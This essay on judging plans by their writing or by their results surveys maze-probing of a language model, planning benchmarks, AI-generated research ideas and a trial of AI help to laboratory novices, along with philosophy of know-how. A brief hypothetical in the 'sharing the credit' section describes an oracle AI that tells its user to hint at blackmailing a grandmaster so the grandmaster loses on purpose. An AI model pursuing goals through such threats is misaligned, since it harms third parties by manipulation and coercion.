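An agent can take a wrong turn in a maze because it chose badly or because its picture of the maze is mistaken. Researchers can partly recover that picture from a language model, which is hard to do with a mouse. In their ICML paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate square grids. The model received the whole grid as text, including the walls and the goal, and chose one move at a time.

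The researchers recorded the numbers the model computed internally as it processed each grid, then trained a second program, called a probe, to infer from those numbers what was in every square. The probe got about 70 per cent of the squares right. It usually placed the goal and the model's position close to their true locations, but it was less reliable about walls.

Next, the researchers worked out the best moves on this recovered map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real maze were right for the map. The figure ranged from 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like grids to 88.4 per cent in those with few walls. An outcome measure counts all these moves as errors. A plan measure that allows for the model's beliefs could count more than half of them as sensible choices based on bad information. A writer who misreads the label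 on a coffee machine and writes perfect instructions for a different machine has made the same kind of mistake.

But the model may not have been using the map that the probe recovered. Its moves fitted the real maze better overall than they fitted the map. Altering the model's internal numbers changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, so they could not establish that the map caused the moves. With only four possible moves, some wrong moves would also fit an inaccurate map by coincidence.

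There was also some sign of a plan inside the model. Just after it had finished reasoning, Arghal and colleagues could predict its next move from the same internal numbers 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. Any plan the model had was sketchy beyond the next few steps. The researchers could predict all of the first five moves only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent by guessing.

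### Questions answered in words

Alan Turing's 1950 test takes place entirely by typing, so a machine needs no face, voice or hands to pass as a person. A judge could ask for a plan for making coffee, then ask what to do if the water tank leaks or there is no milk. These follow-up questions make the test more demanding than an assessment of a finished written plan, because the machine has to revise its plan in reply.

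But the judges are looking for signs of a person, and good planning is only one of them. A machine might give itself away by instantly producing a flawless plan for catering a wedding, and it might pass with a muddled plan that included a joke.

*People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* (Bigelow and Ullman, 2025) starts from a different objection, raised by the philosopher Ned Block. Block imagined a gigantic table of replies covering the first few minutes of every likely conversation. A machine could pass the test by looking up its answers there, without any reasoning. Similarly, a machine with a table of good plans for every kitchen could earn full marks without doing any planning. This is a problem for anyone who prefers to judge plans rather than results because they think plans reveal thought. A written plan is itself a result, and very different processes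 can produce the same one.

Bigelow and Ullman tested whether ordinary people care about the process. They taught online volunteers a simple programming language, then showed them pairs of programs steering a robot through the same maze and asked which program was better. In the first experiment, with about 200 people, 96 per cent of choices favoured the program that reached the goal faster. When the programs differed only in length, 89 per cent favoured the shorter one. When the robots performed alike but one program would have solved many more mazes, 62 per cent favoured that program. In a second experiment, with 323 people and more varied mazes, the corresponding figures were 88, 66 and 62 per cent.

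People do look beyond performance, at least when they can read the program. Their preference for programs that would work in other mazes was modest, since chance alone would give 50 per cent, and "better" is a broader word than "more intelligent". Still, the volunteers saw only one run of each program, and they could learn something about other mazes from the instructions that they could not learn from the run.

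Intelligence tests for people have long included questions that call for a very short plan. The scale that Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published in France in 1908 included the question of what to do after missing a train. David Wechsler's later tests have a section called Comprehension, and one of its best-known questions was what to do on finding a sealed, addressed and stamped envelope in the street. The examiner uses a marking guide to give the answer full, partial or no credit, and doesn't have to watch the person carry out the plan.

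Such questions are quick, and they give a clumsy or frail person the same chance as anyone else. But the marking guide relies on assumptions that do not hold everywhere. Waiting for the next train is a good answer where trains run every hour, but a child who lives where the next one may be a week away could lose marks for giving the better answer there, which is to go home.

### Plans that a program can check

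A computer can mark a plan if someone first writes down the exact rules of the task. PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues released in 2023, tests language models this way. AIMS's *PlanBench*, an online record of published results, contains 11,076 items, with the original judgements on whether the plans were valid.

The check is easiest to follow in an example from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), in which a truck in Paris has to deliver a package to London. The task file lists the facts that hold at the start, such as where the truck is, and the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has conditions and effects. For "drive", the truck must be in a city with a connection to another city, and the action changes the truck's location to that second city.

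The checking program goes through the plan one step at a time. If the conditions for a step hold, it updates the list of facts and continues. Otherwise, the plan fails. After the last step, it compares the list with the goal. A plan that sends the truck along a nonexistent road fails at that step. A plan that unloads the package in Paris and then drives to London contains only permitted steps, but it fails at the end because the package is in the wrong city.

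However well a plan is written, one bad step among hundreds is enough to fail this check. But the program compares the plan with a model of the world, not with the world itself. Suppose that, under the rules for a kitchen, switching on a machine with water and ground coffee in it produces coffee. A plan that follows these rules will pass even if the real machine is unplugged, because the rules do not cover plugs. The check can also reject a plan that would work, such as borrowing a cup from a neighbour, if nobody has put borrowing on the list of actions.

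Language models have improved very quickly at planning within such rules. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight areas, including deliveries, lifts, planetary rovers and stacking blocks. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new ones had up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceeded 1,000 steps. Each language model had one attempt at each task and no tools. For comparison, conventional planning programs, which search systematically for a valid sequence of steps, had 30 minutes per task.

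They also ran a disguised version that replaced the names of all objects, actions and relations with random strings of letters. The logic stayed the same, but a model could no longer use knowledge of trucks and roads. The conventional programs don't use the meanings of names, so their scores could not change.

| Planner | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
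| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more ordinary tasks than Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 International Planning Competition. With the names disguised, Gemini solved about 6 per cent fewer tasks, while GPT-5 solved 26 per cent fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41 per cent fewer. Familiar words therefore helped all three models, though Gemini mostly did not need them.

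Gemini's written reasoning showed that in four of the eight areas it often recognised the underlying puzzle despite the disguise, and it may have seen similar puzzles in training. But recognition does not seem to explain its success, because it lost seven tasks overall in those four areas and seven in the other four.

The test accepted any valid plan, so it did not fully measure plan quality. In the block-stacking tasks, Gemini often took every block down to the table and built the required stacks from scratch, even when part of a stack could have stayed in place. These plans earned the same mark as shorter ones would have. Conventional programs are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they can solve some tasks within seconds on one ordinary processor. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but these results already overturn the older view that language models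 cannot plan.

### Research ideas before and after the work

A checking program's score predicts a plan's success only as well as the program's rules describe the task. For most plans that people care about, nobody can write those rules, so experts have to read the plan and judge it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgments predict success.

The researchers began with research proposals from an earlier study, some written by human experts and others by a system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of them proposed new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce social bias or factual errors. Expert reviewers had already scored the written proposals without knowing who wrote them.

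Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a proposal on a topic they had chosen. Of the proposals, 19 came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could adjust details of the experiments but not the main method. They spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the proposals and wrote short papers on the results. A new group of 58 experts, who also did not know where the ideas came from, reviewed the papers and code.

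| Average score, from 1 to 10 | People's ideas, on paper | People's ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas scored higher than people's on all four measures on paper, but lower on all four after execution. With only 43 projects, the difference after execution could be chance. The scores of the model's ideas also fell significantly more than those of people's ideas on every measure, which is much less likely to be chance. An idea's score on paper was mostly a weak guide to its score after execution. The model's ideas that had seemed most exciting on paper tended to be somewhat less exciting after execution.

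Good research ideas often fail, so one failed project would not show that its idea was bad. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for a drop in scores across 24 projects, particularly when people's ideas kept most of theirs.

Careless execution does not explain the fall either. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for following the original idea, and exactly the same average for the quality of the code. The researchers who carried out the proposals made about three changes to each one in both groups. Some changes did matter. In one of the model's proposals, native speakers and cultural experts were to rate a program's output, which was a major reason the proposal had excited reviewers. The researcher who carried it out replaced them with an automatic judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six of the model's ideas lost a human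 study in this way, but the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded these six.

The larger difference was in the evidence reviewers had. When they had only the proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, reviewers could see whether they did. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measurements and high computing costs, which they had rarely mentioned before. A proposal can leave out such details without looking incomplete. The person assigned to carry out one proposal found it so vague that the method would have needed new ideas, so Si and colleagues stopped that project and excluded it.

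The study covers one kind of research and one model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the quality of models' ideas in late 2026. It is stronger evidence about how readers judge plans, because qualified experts overrated one group of plans by one to two points out of ten and did not do the same with the other.

### When a plan only sounds right

These results support the objection that readers reward plausibility. A reader who cannot try a plan looks for signs of a good one, such as a sensible order, the right technical terms and an answer to the obvious difficulty. A language model learns from text in which good plans have these features, and it can reproduce them, as people can, whether or not the steps would work. Its instructions for an unfamiliar coffee machine might mention descaling and the ideal water temperature but leave out the safety catch that stops this machine from starting.

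Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that the reliability of such judges varies greatly between tasks, so researchers have to check them against human judgements. Models that review scientific papers also focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

A defender of the plan measure can reply that the fault lies with the readers, which is a good reply when somebody knows the task's rules and probabilities. In the maze with two rooms, confident writing could not make "small room first" the better plan, because anyone can work out the average number of steps. Nor would it change the checking program's result. The reply does not work for a research proposal, because the rules that decide success are partly what the research is meant to discover.

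Examiners can still reduce the advantage of plausible writing. They can ask the author to predict what will happen at each step and test a few predictions without carrying out the whole plan. They can also change a detail of the kitchen and see whether the author adjusts the plan. Si and colleagues suggest training computer programs on the results of past projects to estimate how well a new idea would work. An examiner could then score a proposal in minutes, but the program would need records of projects that people had carried out, and it could misjudge an idea unlike any of them.

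## What a plan is and what it leaves to whoever carries it out

To judge whether a plan worked, we have to know what would count as carrying it out, and that depends on the kind of plan. People use the word "plan" for a fixed sequence of steps, a policy that specifies an action for every observation, a message that guides someone competent, and an intention. Each leaves a different share of the work to whoever carries it out.

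### Four things called a plan

In classical AI planning, a plan is a series of actions that will reach the goal from any starting situation that fits the description the planner received (Weld, 1999, *Recent Advances in AI Planning*). The plans for delivering a package from Paris to London were of this kind. Whoever carries out such a plan has nothing to decide, but it is guaranteed to work only if the description was right and nothing interferes.

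A policy can deal with interference. If somebody wrote one out in full, the executor would only have to find the entry that matched everything observed so far. "If the tank is empty, fill it; if the tank is cracked, use a saucepan" is a small piece of a policy for making coffee.

A message to a competent person can be much shorter. A host might leave a guest a note that reads "coffee in the blue tin, and the switch sticks". The host can leave out nearly all the steps because the guest already knows how to make coffee and can see the kitchen.

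An intention is a plan that somebody has settled on. Someone who intends to serve coffee at four buys milk in the morning and turns down an invitation for half past three. A writer can describe the same plan without committing to it, and so can a language model that produces ten plans for one afternoon. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of how people communicate with machines, discusses an influential theory from 1960 that defined an intention as the unfinished part of a plan already under way. Suchman objects that people form intentions they never act on. They also act intentionally without a plan, as when a driver brakes because a child has run into the road.

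### Why nobody writes out the whole policy

Suppose that making coffee takes 20 steps, and that after each step the machine may hum, stay silent or leak. There are 3 possible histories after one step, 9 after two, and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, after 20. Writing out a branch for each of these 3.5 billion histories would take about 110 years at one per second, and a real kitchen offers many more than three possible observations at each step.

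Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued against giving an agent a table for looking up what to do in each situation, because such a table usually grows exponentially as tasks become more complex. Ginsberg concluded that an agent has to look at its situation and think before it acts. Ned Block's imaginary table of replies would have the same problem.

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the calculation applies to arbitrary policies, in which the right action in one situation is no guide to the right action in another. Real tasks have more structure. Chapman wrote a program that copies a stack of lettered blocks, using 45 blocks that can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. It acts correctly in all of them, although the circuit that chooses its actions has only 152 logic gates. The program keeps track of a few places at a time and ignores everything else. If other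 blocks cover the one it needs, it moves them to the table without identifying them. Chapman admitted that the task was trivial and that the program did not have to interpret real images. But his reply is a good one for many chores, because a single rule such as "wipe up any spill and carry on" covers an enormous number of the 3.5 billion branches.

Nobody knows a short rule of this kind for winning at chess, and a plan with a reply to every possible move would be too large. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, an online discussion of AI safety, considers an oracle, a program that only answers questions. One commenter asks how it could answer a person who wanted a plan for beating a grandmaster, and suggests that it would give an opening move and the instruction to "observe the board position, then ask for another plan".

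That plan fits on one line and leaves almost all of the planning for later. If the person goes back to the oracle before each move, the oracle chooses every move and the person only carries them out. An examiner who scored only the first answer would learn which opening the oracle prefers but very little about how well it plays.

### Directions for someone who can look around

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) compares two accounts of how people and robots use plans. In the first, a plan is a program that the executor follows mechanically, handing control back to the planner when it gets into trouble. This requires a clever planner but not a clever executor. In the second, a plan is a communication that the executor interprets, as people interpret spoken directions, and uses as one resource among others in deciding what to do next.

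They give several reasons to doubt that plans are programs. Finding a sequence of actions that is sure to work can take an unmanageable amount of computing. Other people and events change the situation while the executor is carrying out the plan. A stupid executor needs every detail spelled out, and no planner can supply them all for a realistically complex task. Someone also has to connect the words of the plan with the things in front of the executor. A program for stacking blocks may contain the instruction to put A on B, but on a real table it can take work and knowledge to tell which block is A.

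Agre and Chapman's main example is the walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. They gave three people who did not know the area one sentence of directions, which included crossing Essex Street, going left up the hill and taking the first right. All three found the station. The directions left out that Essex Street had no sign at that crossing, that a fence forced a short detour, and that the entrance to a car park did not count as the "first right". The walkers could work this out when they got there. "The hill" was clear because they could see only one.

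Someone who carries out a plan competently may even go against its wording. Agre and Chapman filmed pairs of people playing cooperative video games. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other might first turn right to shoot a monster that would otherwise have attacked from behind. If there was no left turn but an obvious right one, the listener might assume that the speaker had mixed up left and right. People watching the films would generally agree that the player had followed the instruction. A program that checked the moves against the words would have marked many of these players wrong.

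Agre and Chapman also propose, with little direct evidence, that people use their own plans in much the same way as they use someone else's. This matters for the plan measure because even a person carrying out their own plan would still have most of the work to do. People do have one advantage with their own plans, since someone who writes "milk" on a shopping list usually remembers which kind, but they still have to work out what to do if the shop has run out.

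Suchman extends the argument by contrasting two kinds of navigator, an example she takes from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands now called Chuuk, sets off towards an island and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water against the boat. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. A test that scored people on describing their plans would give the European a high score and the Trukese navigator almost nothing, even if both reached their islands.

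In Suchman's view, all action resembles the Trukese navigator's, including the European navigator's, because a charted course does not determine how to handle the next wave. People use plans to think about what to do, but plans do not determine what people do. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can see it. The traveller still has to work out how the map corresponds to the ground, and cannot do so from the map alone.

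A longer plan still leaves this work to whoever carries it out. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel asked students to write down a short conversation and everything the speakers had understood by it. Each time he asked for more precision, their explanations needed explaining, and they finally gave up.

Some executors follow a plan exactly. A robot on a production line can repeat fixed movements successfully for years because engineers have made sure the next part is always where the program requires it. The engineers have done in advance the interpreting that a person in an unfamiliar kitchen has to do as they go. Plans still matter under Suchman's argument. Without that one sentence of directions, the three walkers in Boston would have had to find the subway some other way.

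### Monitoring and replanning

Researchers who built classical planners knew that a plan could go wrong, so they designed systems to monitor its execution and make a new plan when necessary. Suchman describes how this worked in Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began building in the mid-1960s to move between rooms and shift objects. A program called STRIPS worked backwards from the goal to find a sequence of actions. A second program, PLANEX, treated each movement as roughly accurate and added a small margin of error to its estimate of Shakey's position. When the total margin grew large enough, PLANEX used a camera to locate the robot.

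NOAH, a later system from the same institute, made plans for people to carry out. It gave an apprentice one instruction and asked whether the job was done. If the apprentice answered no, NOAH gave more detailed instructions. A skilled person could therefore carry out the same plan with fewer instructions than a beginner. NOAH could also explain what a step was for.

Agre and Chapman criticized replanning after a failure, comparing it to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. This approach also misses opportunities. A person going to the kitchen to fetch a pen may pass one on a desk outside the door. No step of the plan has failed, so if the monitor detects only failures, the person will continue into the kitchen.

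This criticism is strongest against planners that rarely reconsider their plans. A planner that reconsiders the goal after every action could notice the pen. The language model that had to bring Tom his coffee worked a little like this, since it named one action at a time and was then told the result. But the more often a planner revises its plan, the less an examiner can learn from the original text about what the executor finally does.

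### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) divides optimization, the search for good results, into two kinds. A selection process can try many options and find out how good each one is, and only its final choice counts. A control process takes a single path through the world. Each choice has consequences and can change which options come next, and the process never observes where other paths would have led. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. *Control vs Selection*, a later online essay, describes finding the same target by selection, using an imaginary device that could teleport its user to any point in space and back.

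Comparing imagined plans is a form of selection. In the same essay's example, someone who wants a house can consider several blueprints and build only one. The writer can likewise compare five ways of making coffee without using any beans, whereas the maker had only one kitchen and had to mop up the water.

Comparing options in the mind has its own drawbacks, which *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) illustrates with a pile of rocks. The task is to find the heaviest rock that does not outweigh a reference weight. One method is to compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best so far. Another is to weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. You can also use the spreadsheet later to answer other questions, such as which rock is the lightest. But the scale may be inaccurate, someone may mistype a number, and someone still has to go back to the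 pile and pick up the right rock. Similarly, a planner who has chosen the best plan in imagination may have made mistakes along the way, and someone still has to carry out the plan.

Chess programs combine selection and control. They select each move by comparing many possible continuations, but playing a real game is control because every move counts. Demski explains that such a system can be measured as a selector, by whether it picks options that are good according to its own model of the world, or as a controller, by whether it achieves its goals in the real environment. The first is close to a plan measure that allows for the planner's beliefs, and the second is close to an outcome measure.

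The distinction also helps explain a difficulty with Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, which depends on a list of possible outcomes. A selector works with a definite set of options, but for a controller, somebody has to decide which other outcomes were possible, and there may be no single correct answer.

Demski is unsure where to draw the line between selection and control. Natural selection tries out many organisms, but each trial has real consequences, as in control. Demski considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, and whether a game-playing program needs both. Even so, after a plan is selected, somebody in the kitchen still has to carry it out, and can take only one path.

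### Sharing the credit

A plan's success therefore belongs jointly to its author and its executor. Suppose an examiner tests two written plans for an awkward espresso machine, a short one that mentions only the faulty valve and a long one that explains everything. These success rates are invented:

| | Experienced baristas | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 90% | 5% |
| Short plan | 95% | 10% |
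| Long plan | 92% | 60% |

Each plan's success rate depends on who carries it out. An examiner who recruited baristas would rank the short plan first, and one who recruited beginners would rank the long plan first. Subtracting the top row shows that the short plan adds 5 percentage points for either group, while the long one adds 2 for baristas and 55 for beginners. An overall score would depend on how many baristas and beginners the examiner expected to use the plans, much as universal intelligence depends on the weights of the environments.

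A plan can also be short because its author thought carefully about who would use it. As Chapman points out, a plan for intelligent users needs to give instructions only where the right course is not clear. An examiner who marks for completeness will penalise an author for leaving out instructions those users didn't need.

A planner can also allow for the weaknesses of the person who carries out the plan. The commenter on the chess oracle imagined it worrying that the person might have a heart attack or grow arrogant and spoil a perfect plan. An oracle that wanted the plan most likely to work might tell the person to ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would take this as a threat to reveal an affair and would try to lose gracefully. The person would need very little skill at chess to carry out this plan.

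### Novices in a laboratory

A randomized trial measures the same difference as the subtraction in the espresso example. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Language models were already outperforming experts on written biology tests, and there were concerns that they might help novices acquire skills that can be misused. The trial tested how much the models helped with the physical work.

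They assigned 77 of the novices at random to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. All the novices had first taken a four-hour course in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks in four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group each novice was in.

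The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain this difference. When Hong and colleagues counted everyone who had started the trial, they found no significant difference on any individual task either.

There were some signs of a modest benefit. People with language models tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. A value below 1 would mean that the models made success less likely.

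Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of a model's answers than novices can. An expert may notice a mistake, ask a precise follow-up question and fit the advice into a familiar routine, while a novice may not realise that anything is wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which may mean they lacked skills that are easier to show than to describe. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

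The small number of successes limits what the trial can show. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one. Since then, developers have released much stronger models, and people have had more practice using models.

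The trial fits the idea that a text can be enough for an expert and useless to a novice, but it did not test that idea directly, because no experts took part. Some failures were also the models' fault, since they often gave wrong answers on one task, though an expert might have corrected them. To separate the effect of the instructions from the skill of the people following them, researchers would have to give the same error-checked instructions to novices and experts, and compare each group with similar people who had no instructions.

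## Knowing how to say it and knowing how to do it

An expert and a novice can read the same correct instructions, and perhaps only the expert will be able to use them. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, an address to the Aristotelian Society, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) argued that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing that something is true. On his view, no number of additional facts would be enough to enable the novice to use the instructions.

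Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim the clever player can think of. The opponent memorises them and can recite them, but may still play stupidly. The opponent may not think of the right maxim when it is needed, or may think of it but not see how to apply it. Conversely, someone can cook very well without ever having considered a general statement about cooking.

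Ryle argued against the view that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of thinking accompanies and steers it. He held that acting intelligently is doing one thing in a certain manner, just as a dancer's grace is a way of moving rather than an extra movement. If he is right, the maker who searched the kitchen sensibly showed intelligence in the search itself, with or without a silent plan.

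### The regress

Philosophers disagree about how to reconstruct Ryle's main argument. One version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has three premises, which in plain words are:

1. Anyone who does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some fact.
3. To use their knowledge of a fact, a person must consider that fact.

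Suppose the maker pours a cup of coffee. By the first premise, the maker uses knowledge of how to pour. By the second, this is knowledge of a fact, perhaps that tilting the jug slowly prevents splashing. By the third, the maker must consider that fact. But considering a fact is also something people do, so the first premise applies again. The maker must know how to consider the fact about the jug, which means knowing and considering a second fact, and so on without end. Nobody could complete the series, so nobody could pour coffee. Since people do pour coffee, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejected the second.

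Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with written instructions. To follow a manual, a reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skill required instructions, using the manual would require a second manual, which would require a third, and so on. Some skills must therefore work without instructions.

Ryle borrows another version from Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but cannot see that one follows from the other. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts and recites this but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and another fact of the same kind will not help. The pupil needs to be able to draw the conclusion, which is different from accepting another statement.

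Critics have mostly attacked the first and third premises. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room automatically use their knowledge that turning the knob will open the door, without stating it to themselves. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) argued that the first premise holds only for intentional actions. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who falls over does not. Similarly, a driver who brakes at a red light may consider the fact that the light is red without considering it intentionally, in which case the series stops after one step.

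One attempt by Ryle's defenders to repair his argument drops any mention of considering facts and assumes only that using a fact requires knowing how to use it. But then using know-how would presumably require further know-how, and Ryle would face the same regress as everyone else.

A more promising repair, which the encyclopedia traces to a 2017 paper by Brian Weatherson, applies only to intelligent performances. People can choose well or badly which maxim fits a situation, even when they don't choose deliberately. If choosing well takes know-how, and know-how is only knowledge of further facts, they must also choose well among those facts, and so on. Defenders of the second premise can reply that a good choice may be evidence of know-how even if know-how didn't guide it, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This reply stops the regress but doesn't explain why the expert keeps choosing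 well.

Ryle's argument seems to refute the view that people silently recite instructions to themselves before every intelligent act, and some scholars think he intended no more than that. It does not prove that know-how is something other than knowledge of facts. The narrower result still matters for a test that asks people to describe their plans, because someone who made coffee may have had no plan to describe.

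### Knowing a way to swim

Stanley and Williamson also had a theory of their own, which philosophers call intellectualism. Part of the case for it comes from grammar. To know where the mugs are is to know, of some place, that the mugs are there. They proposed that "how" works like "where", so to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for oneself to swim.

Knowing that something is a way to swim seems far too easy to count as knowing how to swim. An instructor can point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." A beginner who believes this knows that it is a way to swim, but would still drown if thrown into the pool. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) makes the same point about football, where knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

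Stanley and Williamson answered that the beginner knows the relevant fact, but not in the way a swimmer does. Philosophers already accepted that a person can grasp one fact under different "modes of presentation", or ways of thinking about it. For example, a man may see in a mirror that somebody's coat is on fire without realizing that the coat is his own, and he will not start beating out the flames until he does. Stanley and Williamson argued that, similarly, the swimmer grasps the fact about swimming under a practical mode of presentation and the beginner does not.

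The theory then depends on what a practical mode contains. If the term is only a label for whatever the swimmer has and the beginner lacks, it explains nothing. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese makes the most definite proposal, comparing practical modes to computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations its machine can perform and specifies how to combine them. Someone who represents swimming practically represents it as instructions they can carry out, down to the smallest part, and so has the ability to swim.

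Pavese's comparison implies that no written plan is practical in itself, because whether a representation is practical depends on who has it. "Fill the tank" might be a basic operation for an adult in the kitchen, but a child might need a page of further instructions, and a machine without a gripper might be unable to do it.

Critics argue that this reintroduces Ryle's distinction under another name. John Koethe worried that practical modes presuppose the know-how they are supposed to explain. The comparison with programs does not fully answer this worry, because it relies on operations the system can already perform. Other philosophers object that the representations that control skilled movement are not conceptual, so grasping a fact, even practically, could not account for them. Pavese has since added a second, non-conceptual kind of practical representation. Glick (2015), in *Practical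 modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to practical modes does not solve the beginner's problem.

Stanley later tried to answer without them. "You could swim like that" may mean that you could after training, or that you could with your body as it is now, and Stanley suggested that only knowledge of the second fact is know-how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample that it credits to Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, but her physical state is otherwise unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, but she would still drown in the pool.

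A more radical criticism is that both sides have misread Ryle. Julia Tanney argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* that practical modes restart the regress, since we can still ask whether someone has grasped the fact under the correct mode. Tanney also denies that "know how" and "know that" name two states in the head. When a puppy has learned to sit on command, we can say it knows how to sit when told or it knows that it should, and in that context we mean the same thing.

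Stanley and Williamson's example of a ski instructor who can teach a difficult stunt but cannot do it is a problem for anyone who equates know-how with performance. Many people would say the instructor knows how the stunt is done, and some would say the instructor knows how to do it. On Pavese's account, the instructor seems to lack know-how in the sense that matters. Whichever description is right, an examiner has to watch people ski to find out who can do the stunt. Intellectualists and their critics can agree on that, so we can choose a test before they settle their dispute.

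### Tacit knowledge and two kinds of mistake

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a related point in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a given angle of lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so doubling the speed reduces it to a quarter.

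Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and those who do can't use it, because they would fall before they finished the calculation. But Polanyi did state the rule, so the knowledge can be put into words even though it is tacit for the cyclist. Ryle likewise held that we can always explain, in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed. A computer that measured lean and speed many times a second could steer by Polanyi's rule, even though a cyclist can't.

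When a plan fails, it helps to distinguish a mistake in what was written from a mistake in what was done, as Elizabeth Anscombe did in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists are identical. Suppose both lists include "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective can correct the mistake in the second list by changing the word. The shopper's list was right but he bought the wrong thing, so he has to go back for the butter.

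A step in a plan is often both an instruction and a prediction, so it can fail in two ways. For example, a plan for making coffee might tell a householder to "press the left-hand button to start the water". If the householder presses the right-hand button, the mistake is in carrying out the plan. If the householder presses the left-hand button and it starts the cleaning cycle, the writer described the machine wrongly. Neither case produces coffee, so measuring only the outcome doesn't show whether the writer or the householder made the mistake.

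### Children who state a rule and break it

So far the argument has relied on imaginary swimmers and chess players. Psychologists have looked for real people who can say what to do but fail to do it, and the most familiar examples are small children sorting cards. Zelazo, Muller and colleagues review these experiments, several of which they ran themselves, in *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (2003).

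The standard test uses two trays, marked, for example, with a blue rabbit and a red boat. The child sorts cards showing red rabbits and blue boats. In the colour game, the red rabbits go with the red boat. After five cards, the experimenter announces a new game of sorting by shape, so the red rabbits now go with the blue rabbit. The experimenter repeats the new rules before every card.

In a 1995 experiment, every child sorted the cards correctly in the first game. After the switch to a second game, 65 per cent of the three- to four-year-olds failed, and 75 per cent of the five-year-olds passed. In 89 per cent of cases, a child got all five cards right or all five wrong.

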